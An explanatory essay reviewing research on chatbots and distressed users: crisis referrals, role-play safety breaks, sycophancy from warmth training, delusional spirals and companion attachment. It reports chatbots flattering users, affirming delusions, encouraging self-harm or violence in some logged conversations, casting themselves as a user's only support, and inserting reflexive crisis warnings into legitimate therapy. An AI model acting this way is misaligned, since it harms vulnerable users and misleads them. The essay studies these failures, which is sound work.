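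The survey results were milder. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, refusals averaged 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to neutral. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49). Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves. The scenarios that people rated came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so they leaned towards bad experiences, but on average people still did not judge refusals to be very harmful.

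### The case for firm limits

Some of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to defer to humans in a crisis, mainly because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take what it says. One said, though, that being given only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". One user who had been angry and sad at a refusal later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, but added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

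The risk of continuing can also grow with the length of the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Self-reports can't establish what the chatbots wrote, but where a report is accurate, a flat refusal would have been much better for the teenager than the chatbot's reply.

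All this supports firm limits on what the chatbot supplies more strongly than it supports ending the conversation. In the example, the chatbot can refuse to write the goodbye however often the user rephrases the request, and still ask whether they are safe. That would meet most of Ni and Yang's objection, but it wouldn't fully satisfy the clinicians, because the model could say something harmful in any further message.

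Automatic caution can also interfere with treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, on a scale where 1 is best. They calmed patients who were supposed to stay with the memory, or inserted crisis hotline numbers into a planned exercise.

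Suhas and colleagues attribute this to safety training. However, language models did the grading, and a person alone with a companion chatbot hasn't agreed to exposure therapy, so calming them down may be right. The study is better evidence that models apply the same cautious habits everywhere than that those habits harm ordinary users.

### What chatbots do when the user says no

Users often decline a referral, and until recently nobody had systematically tested what chatbots do next. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians wrote at three levels of severity: a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act.

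Whenever a reply recommended contacting a person or service, the simulated user declined, saying, for example, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". This continued until a reply contained no referral or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history for ten messages, regardless of the replies. *Persistence* is the number of the user's refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. A chatbot that repeats its referral after one refusal and drops it after the second scores 1.

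Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all first referrals named a specific service. All 17 chatbots had therefore done what the California and New York laws require when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They differed widely in what they did after the user refused the referral. Mean persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5, which repeated the referral after only one or two refusals across its 150 conversations, to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots dropped the referral after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still included a referral after the tenth refusal.

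The table shows six of the chatbots, from most to least persistent. The first and last columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the others are shares of replies to a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asks about safety | Offers to keep talking | Asks what prevents the user seeking help | Refers again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
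| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 79.9% | 96.7% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 76.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were similarly persistent but behaved quite differently. Opus asked about safety in every reply to a user's refusal, and in 76% of conversations it recommended outside help again after the subject had changed. DeepSeek almost never raised outside help again after a change of subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept referring the user elsewhere but hardly ever asked whether they were safe. Its 1,491 replies to refusals were all worded differently, so they weren't a fixed message from a safety filter.

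The severity of the first message affected persistence less than the choice of chatbot did. Average persistence was 3.01 after a wish to be dead and 4.27 after a stated intention to act. Severity had a larger effect on whether the chatbot referred the user again after the change of subject, which happened in 40.0% of conversations in the mildest group and 68.4% in the most severe. But in nearly a third of the conversations that began with an intention to act, the chatbot talked about castles and never mentioned outside help again.

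Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots and found that the newer version of each persisted less in referring users to other help. Most of the change came from OpenAI's two lines, whose scores fell by about half. Both Claude lines were already near zero. Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 to 9.33, partly because the newer version sometimes returned a blank reply, which counted as dropping the referral. Without those conversations, the scores were 10.00 and 9.75. The audit can't show why persistence fell. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject automatic referrals in their written targets, so part of the decline may be intentional.

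Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the user's first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", and asked about the user's safety without mentioning outside help. This is probably the most worrying pattern in the audit, because an isolated user could take such a reply as agreement that they need nobody else. It is also among the least certain, because a language model coded the replies and agreed least well with the human coder on this measure. Three other models that coded a sample of the same replies found the behaviour less often, in 14.5% to 28.0% of replies, compared with 35.0% for the first model.

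### Is more persistence better?

The audit doesn't show whether a chatbot should keep suggesting outside help after a user declines it, because no real people took part and it didn't measure effects on anyone's safety. Someone who declines help may accept it an hour later, which is a reason to mention it again. But after five refusals, a sixth reminder may lead them to close the app and lose the only conversation they were having. A low score can mean that the chatbot has stopped encouraging the user to seek outside help, or that it has stopped repeating a phone number the user already has and is trying another approach.

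The score is harder to interpret because the user was scripted, had no age or history, and never softened, explained themselves or changed their mind. In one scripted refusal, the user tells the chatbot "you're the only one I can actually talk to", which also discloses serious isolation. A chatbot that asked how this had come about, without including a referral in the same reply, would be scored as having dropped the subject.

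Nepal and colleagues also used a developer interface with no system prompt, so the results don't show what people see in the consumer apps. In the Claude app, for example, the helpline banner might still show a number after the model stops mentioning it. None of the 17 models was a dedicated companion such as Replika, and a character's instructions could make a model more persistent or less.

### Asking what stands in the way

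Suicide-prevention courses for laypeople are known as *gatekeeper training*. One of them, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), teaches people to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the other person that help is worth accepting, and then put them in touch with a service. The chatbots were almost perfect at referral, at least in their first replies, 72.6% of which also asked about the user's safety. They mostly lacked persuasion, which in gatekeeper training involves finding out why the person doesn't want help and working on those reasons together.

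Chatbots urged the user to seek outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 173 (2.0%) of them. The three most persistent chatbots wrote nearly half of the 8,818 replies, so they strongly affect the overall rate, but none of the 17 chatbots asked often. In some replies, the chatbot guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for instance by saying that a helpline was free and confidential, but the human coder did not count this as asking.

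A chatbot that guesses why someone is reluctant to call a crisis line can miss the real reason. One woman told Tang and colleagues that she was wary of the American crisis line 988, partly because a call might bring police to her home. Crisis lines in the United States can send emergency services without the caller's consent if they judge the danger to be imminent, so telling her that the service is confidential would not address that fear. If the chatbot asked what worried her about calling, it could help her think of someone else to contact, such as a friend or a doctor. One professional in the same study suggested asking which of two services the person would be more likely to use, because having a choice reminds them that they are still in control.

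Reluctance of this kind is common. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide-prevention helpline's website. Although 70% of them score high, fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. People who do call often don't go on to treatment. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, cites an American study in which 44% of suicidal or crisis callers with a referral went on to use mental health care. The main barriers for the others were their attitude to treatment, its cost and the difficulty of getting it.

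It is less clear that asking about obstacles would change what people do. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, says that gently challenging a person's reluctance can increase the use of crisis resources, but that nobody has examined whether chatbots can do this. Nepal and colleagues cite an older review, which found that programmes to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour. A chatbot can only talk, whereas a gatekeeper can also wait with someone or drive them to a clinic.

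Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that general chatbots should help users reach proven forms of support. They criticise both replies that only refuse or refer and open-ended imitations of therapy. Morris works for Koko, an organisation that provides mental health support online, so he has a professional interest in this approach. Still, it suits the user with the dog. The chatbot would keep helping with the message to the sister, because a truthful message might lead her to visit.

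### When should a character step out of its role?

On a companion app, the user may be role-playing with a character such as a ship's captain or a vampire. Suddenly giving out a helpline number interrupts the story, but if the chatbot stays in character, a real warning can be mistaken for dialogue.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small 2025 pilot study, tested how ten chatbots, two companions and eight in the role of therapist, responded to six highly problematic proposals from simulated teenagers. The companions endorsed 58% of the proposals on average, and the therapist bots 25%. All ten reacted immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a girl with depression said she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", three chatbots, including both companions, missed what she meant and supported the idea. One companion described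 eternity as "a place where we could be together, free from pain and suffering".

Two companions are too few for a reliable comparison with therapist bots. The mistake is understandable because lovers in romance and fantasy often talk about eternity, so a character playing one would naturally say yes.

A workable rule is for the model to step out of the story whenever the user's words could be about their own life. Signs include a real person's name, a mention of tonight, or a sudden shift from speaking as a character to speaking as themselves. If the meaning is unclear, the model can pause and ask, "I'm stepping out of the story for a moment. Are you yourself thinking about ending your life?" A user who was only writing a sad scene can carry on after a few seconds.

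How the chatbot steps out of character probably matters too. Tang and colleagues left romantic and sexual roleplay out of their study, so it offers only indirect guidance. The woman who preferred blunt refusals wanted to know when a safeguard had taken over, which favours an obvious change of voice over a helpline number given in the character's voice. She also liked a message from Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it didn't blame her. The message is kinder than a reprimand, but it presents a safety rule as a gap in the character's knowledge. Saying plainly that the app pauses the story when someone may be in danger would avoid blame just as well and be more honest.

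Deciding when the character should return is harder. Users will learn to say they are fine if that brings it back immediately, and they will learn not to mention suicide if it stays away all night. The same woman suggested a "listening mode", in which the user could keep talking but the AI would not answer in its familiar voice. The model could use a plain voice of this kind while the danger seemed real, and tell the user that the character would be back later. Nobody appears to have tested this.

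The app can avoid some of the shock by explaining beforehand that the character will step aside when someone's safety is in doubt. Ni and Yang recommend this, and both the users and the professionals in Tang and colleagues' study wanted it. On sites where users write the characters, the rule also has to override the character's description. Otherwise, a user who writes "never break character" just to keep the story immersive would switch the safeguard off.

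## Can a chatbot be warm without agreeing with everything?

A chatbot that keeps talking to a distressed user will eventually have to respond to a belief that may be wrong. Suppose a man writes, "My manager and two colleagues stopped talking when I walked in. They're getting ready to sack me." The reply can be warm or cold, and it can agree with him or not.

| | Agrees | Doesn't agree |
|---|---|---|
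| Warm | "How awful. You're right, they're obviously pushing you out." | "That must have been horrible to walk in on. People go quiet for all sorts of reasons, though. Has anything else happened?" |
| Cold | "Yes, they probably are." | "A silence isn't evidence of that." |

In their written targets, OpenAI and Anthropic both call for something like a warm reply that doesn't agree with the user, but training can easily produce warm agreement instead.

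### Why training links warmth to agreement

People often comfort each other by agreeing. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, cite research showing that people soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid directness to protect their relationships. Warm phrases and agreement will therefore often appear together in the human writing used to train a model. Raters may strengthen the link if they prefer a kind reply to a correct one. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, language models in public use affirm users about 50% more often than people do.

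The comparisons used in preference training may not reveal which of the two qualities raters wanted. Suppose a reward model scores replies as

r = αw + βa

where w is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a cold one, and a is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. If raters only ever compare the warm reply that agrees with the cold one that doesn't, and choose the first 88% of the time, the best-fitting gap is two points, so α + β = 2. The raters may have cared only about warmth (α = 2, β = 0) or only about agreement (α = 0, β = 2). The data fit both equally well.

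Comparing a warm reply that agrees with a warm reply that doesn't would separate the effect of warmth from that of agreement. If 73% of raters preferred the one that doesn't agree, the weight on warmth (α) would be 3 and the weight on agreement (β) would be −1, so the reward model would learn to favour warmth and penalise agreement. The link between warmth and agreement therefore seems to come from the training data, and a developer could in principle remove it through further training.

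### The Oxford experiments

In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested what happens when a developer trains only for warmth. They took 1,617 public ChatGPT conversations, spread evenly over factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and other requests, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to be warmer. They told it to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings and say "we", while leaving every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

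The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge, and all had answers that could be checked. The warm models made more errors than the originals in all four areas, from 4.9 percentage points more on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, with an average of 7.43. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worst cases. The gap also depended on what else the user said.

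| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, where the gap was 6.8 points for the question alone. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Warmth training did the most damage with sad users, whom a companion's developer would most want to comfort. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

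Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. All of them except Llama-8b also kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem. A system prompt asking for warmth caused similar losses, but they were smaller and less consistent.

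### Was warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment lacked an important control. A cold rewrite changes the tone too, so they also trained models on the original replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and three models with roughly 8 billion weights each.

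Three of their factual tests also appear in the Oxford study. Average accuracy across those tests and all three models fell by 6.3 points after training on the untouched replies and by 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. In these models, then, the training data lowered accuracy, and the warm tone did not lower it further.

Both results could be right. The Oxford cold controls used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations. Llama-8b, the smallest Oxford model, had no cold control and was the only one to lose general knowledge. Any further training may degrade small models more than large ones. The Oxford study remains the better evidence for large models. A start-up fine-tuning a small open model should first check whether its data are causing the harm.

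A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the Oxford view more than their title suggests. They wrote two sets of replies to the same 4,803 prompts. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the topic: direct for mathematics and law, firm for prompts that invite flattery, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They then tested whether models trained on each set contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. The models trained on uniformly warm replies scored 7, 15 and 29 points lower on honesty than those trained on varied tones. Some of that difference may come from the content of the firm replies as well as their tone.

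Neither version eliminated sycophancy. Varying the tone raised how often Llama resisted agreeing with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%, while uniform warmth left the rate unchanged. The test was so hard that all three original models agreed with the user more than 93% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase sycophancy. In a preliminary trial on one small model, rewarding empathy directly made the model more empathetic, but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

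Other researchers have tried to separate warmth from agreement through training. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), four models became safer after training with a persona low in agreeableness, the personality trait of being accommodating. Their replies were still warmer per word than those of the original models.

The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space. Researchers can look for one direction in that space that corresponds to warmth and another that corresponds to complying with unsafe requests. If the angle between them is θ, moving the model a distance d towards warmth also moves it d × cos θ towards compliance. At 60 degrees, half of the shift carries over, and at 90 degrees none does. In three of the four models, this training left the two directions closer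 to a right angle than ordinary warmth training did. Complying with an unsafe request isn't quite the same as endorsing a false belief, so researchers would still have to test whether the method works for companions.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced agreement with users' opinions to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one piece of text to another. These heads pass on the user's stated opinion before the model has retrieved its answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. If the same holds in emotional conversations, a developer might be able to make a chatbot agree less without changing its tone.

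### Two tests of Claude that point in different directions

In December 2025 Anthropic published two sets of sycophancy results that seem hard to reconcile. One set came from a simulated audit, in which one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model being tested, and another model grades the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. These scores are relative, so we can't tell from them how often the models still failed.

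The other results come from the prefilling test, in which models continue older Claude conversations. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, and it isn't clear what score a perfect model would get. Even so, the company said the results left significant room for improvement.

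Anthropic sees a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy here, since it had trained Haiku to push back more than Opus. But Opus also did very well in the simulated audits, so its gentler training seems to have done little harm in conversations it handled from the start. The harm appeared when it took over a conversation that had already gone wrong. A companion that talks to the same person for months will often be in that position, because one flattering reply stays in the conversation and influences later ones.

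Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the same test for its later models, but its other results suggest progress. For example, sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The trade-off seems to have become smaller, though it still exists.

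### Replying to a delusional belief

Delusions are the hardest case for a chatbot. Agreeing with a delusion may strengthen it, and arguing is unlikely to help because a delusion is, by the standard psychiatric definition, a fixed belief that doesn't change in the face of conflicting evidence.

A chatbot can acknowledge a feeling without confirming the belief behind it. A simple way to check a reply is to ask whether each sentence would still be true if the belief were false. If a user believes they are being watched, "You sound terrified" passes, because the fear is real whatever is causing it. "No wonder you're frightened, with them watching you" sounds just as kind but fails because it treats the belief as true.

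In October 2025, OpenAI published an example of a chatbot replying to a user who says that aircraft hover above their house, steal their thoughts and insert new ones, and who begs for help making it stop. The chatbot first says that the user is clearly scared and under a lot of stress, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It explains that anxious or overwhelmed people can feel targeted when they aren't, and offers a calming exercise based on naming things the user can see, touch and hear. It then suggests talking to a mental health professional, a doctor or someone the user trusts, gives a crisis number, and asks which part feels most frightening.

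This is firmer than the gentle questioning the Model Spec recommends for a calm user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts. That seems right, since this user is in distress and has asked for help. Most of the sentences pass the check, but "Nothing up there can control them" could suggest that something is up there. The chatbot also tells the user they are "paying very close attention", which someone who feels watched might take as praise for noticing. The reply is also very long for a person in a panic.

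Small signs of agreement matter because they can build on each other. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model of a user who weighs evidence perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. In each round she voices an opinion, and she is more likely to voice one she believes strongly. The chatbot then gives the reply that will most strengthen that opinion, whatever it is.

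In a simplified version with invented numbers, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that she has discovered a new law of physics, and each reply triples the odds of whatever she has just said. If she says the discovery is real, her confidence rises to 75%. That makes her more likely to repeat the claim, and repeating it twice would take her to 90% and then 96%. Half of such users would end up certain that they had made a discovery, whether or not they had. Even among users who start at 25%, about 14% would end up certain. An impartial chatbot would move them towards the truth by reporting the evidence as it came. Help Net Security reports that the effect persists even if the user knows in advance that the chatbot may be sycophantic.

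### Messages from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users themselves or their families. Many came to the study through a support group. One had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another had started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

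A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories. On a sample that the researchers also labelled, it matched their majority view 77.9% of the time. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages according to one passage, and in more than 80% according to another. But the category is broad enough to include summarising what the user has said to show understanding, which good listeners also do. This appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. It is more worrying that the chatbots told users in 37.5% of messages that they or their ideas had some grand significance.

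The responses to danger were inconsistent. After the 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in a sixth. (One passage puts encouragement at 17%, apparently by mixing up the two figures.)

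A follow-up, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), examined how users and chatbots influenced each other in over 390,000 messages from 19 people. Users had a strong but brief effect on what the chatbot said next, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The strongest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which fits the poor scores on Anthropic's prefilling test.

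Moore and colleagues selected participants who had come to harm and excluded logs that showed no delusions. This sample can show that widely used chatbots encouraged violence and self-harm, and the order in which behaviours tended to occur within a conversation. It can't show how common these conversations are or, without a comparison group, whether flattery caused the harm. If chatbots flatter unharmed users just as often, the rate of flattery doesn't help predict who will come to harm.

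The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had briefly made more sycophantic in April 2025, accounted for 81% of the conversations, but a very popular model will appear often in any sample. A better study would compare these logs with those of similar people who used the same model as heavily and came to no harm.

### What if the user is right?

A chatbot that has learned to push back may also contradict people who are right, and many sycophancy tests wouldn't reveal this. Every belief that Ibrahim and colleagues added to their questions was false, so a model that contradicted every user would never have counted as sycophantic. A fair test would include as many users with true beliefs as with false ones.

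Suppose a woman writes that her former partner keeps turning up wherever she goes and must be tracking her phone. This could be a delusion, but stalkers do track phones, and the chatbot can't inspect hers. It could ask what she has noticed and help her check which apps and people can see her location. Those checks may reveal a tracker, or give her a chance to discover for herself that she is wrong. Telling her instead that stress makes people feel targeted would be insulting and possibly dangerous. If several checks turn up nothing and she becomes more certain, the chatbot would have good reason to ask about her sleep and whom she has talked to.

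How far the chatbot pushes back should depend on how plausible the claim is and what supports it. If a user says that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their head, a plain denial is safe because that is impossible. How upset the user sounds is a poor guide. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support without answering the question. That response would fail a frightened person with an ordinary question about their medication.

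It is less clear whether pushback drives away the people who most need support. Anthropic reports only that pushback could feel excessive, and none of these studies measured whether users left. An isolated user who feels judged may switch to a more flattering chatbot. But attachment can survive worse than disagreement. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study suspected that the chatbot had lied but wrote that a true friend wouldn't turn their back after one fight.

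Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. These would let the reward model compare two equally warm replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user, a comparison missing from the first example. The user should be right in half of the examples, and the better reply should say so, because otherwise the model would learn to disagree even when the user is right.

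## Should the chatbot discourage attachment?

Even a chatbot that never flatters can become someone's main source of companionship. OpenAI lets adults grow attached to ChatGPT, but wants the model to respond when the attachment starts to replace other people. Companies that make companion chatbots sell the attachment itself. Several trials help show which approach is better for users, though most followed ordinary adults for a month or less.

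### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from emotional reliance by what the user loses because of the attachment. A widow who talks to ChatGPT every evening and sees her daughter on Sundays is an example of healthy use. If she stops answering her daughter's calls because ChatGPT is easier company, she has become emotionally reliant. Her messages might be equally affectionate in both cases, so the model can detect the difference only if she mentions the calls.

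OpenAI's example reply to the user who prefers AI to people is welcoming. The model offers to be there "anytime", but adds that they "deserve connection with others too". It then asks what makes the chatbot easier to talk to, which is probably the most useful part of the reply. The reason might be a stammer, a bullying colleague or a friend's death, and each calls for different help.

The rest of the reply is weaker. If the user prefers the chatbot because it is always available, offering to be there at any time strengthens that preference. The model also praises real people for being able to surprise and challenge the user, which may be what this user wants to avoid. The example stops after one reply, so it leaves out the hard part, which is responding when the user answers that people leave.

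In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour at the time wrote that she wanted ChatGPT to be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds". The company would not give it a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence. Small talk such as "I'm doing well" was acceptable, since constant reminders that the user is talking to software become tiresome.

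### Products that sell a bond

Luka markets Replika as "The AI companion who cares", and subscribers who choose it as a spouse can exchange vows with it. Such a companion could still ask about the user's friends, as a good partner would. But Luka has little commercial reason to train it to do so if the user then spends less time in the app.

Some users become very attached. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 Replika users, who rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend. Only close family scored higher. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn a permanent loss on a 100-point scale, giving Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. The researchers recruited through Replika's online communities, where the keenest users gather, so the surveys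 don't show how common such strong attachment is.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Companion chatbots can reduce loneliness, at least for a few minutes. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a paper from De Freitas's group, people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute chat with one of three chatbots. One was a caring companion, one was a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, and one could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. The group reports causal evidence that companions reduce loneliness, but a rating taken straight after a chat doesn't measure how the person feels the following week.

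Longer studies have less clear results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that it had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A companion therefore need not be addictive for people recruited to try one, but people who seek one out because they are lonely may respond differently.

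MIT and OpenAI jointly ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the teams registered their questions about loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use in advance.

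People assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either of the two voices ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. All the effects were small, with regression coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11. The analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which depended on the assigned group, so these are not purely randomised comparisons.

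Across the whole trial, loneliness fell slightly and so did socialising with real people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot. People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, from about one minute a day to 28, and loneliness may have led them to chat more.

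### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

A separate British trial varied how strongly the chatbot itself sought a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a direction in the internal numbers of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponds to relationship-seeking. This covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, confiding in the user and showing an interest in them. If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is that direction, the altered model works from

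h + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it seek a relationship, and a negative one makes it more formal and distant. The researchers used five settings, from −1 to +1.

They randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the British population, to one of these settings. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The table compares the relationship-seeking settings with the relationship-avoiding ones.

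| What participants reported | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

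Relationship-seeking chatbots were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same month, sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. A company that trains on ratings of first conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will keep enjoying this behaviour.

The friendlier chatbots briefly lifted people's mood but didn't improve their emotional or social health over the month. The difference in emotional health was zero, and the results rule out an average effect on either measure larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations), but they were no worse off than another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. This suggests that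 they missed out on a benefit more than they were harmed, although the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern seen in addiction. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot (roughly 25% of users compared with 21%), and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These figures come from one-sided tests on trends in people's ratings, so they are an early warning and don't show how many people were addicted.

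Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. A developer who tones down an overly effusive companion could therefore make users more attached to it. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the altered model at about λ = 0.28, uncomfortably close to the peak.

### New evidence from 2026

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during that time.

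The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the other group's, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot.

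About 84% of the trial's participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore suggests that even a chatbot people treat as a tool can replace some human contact.

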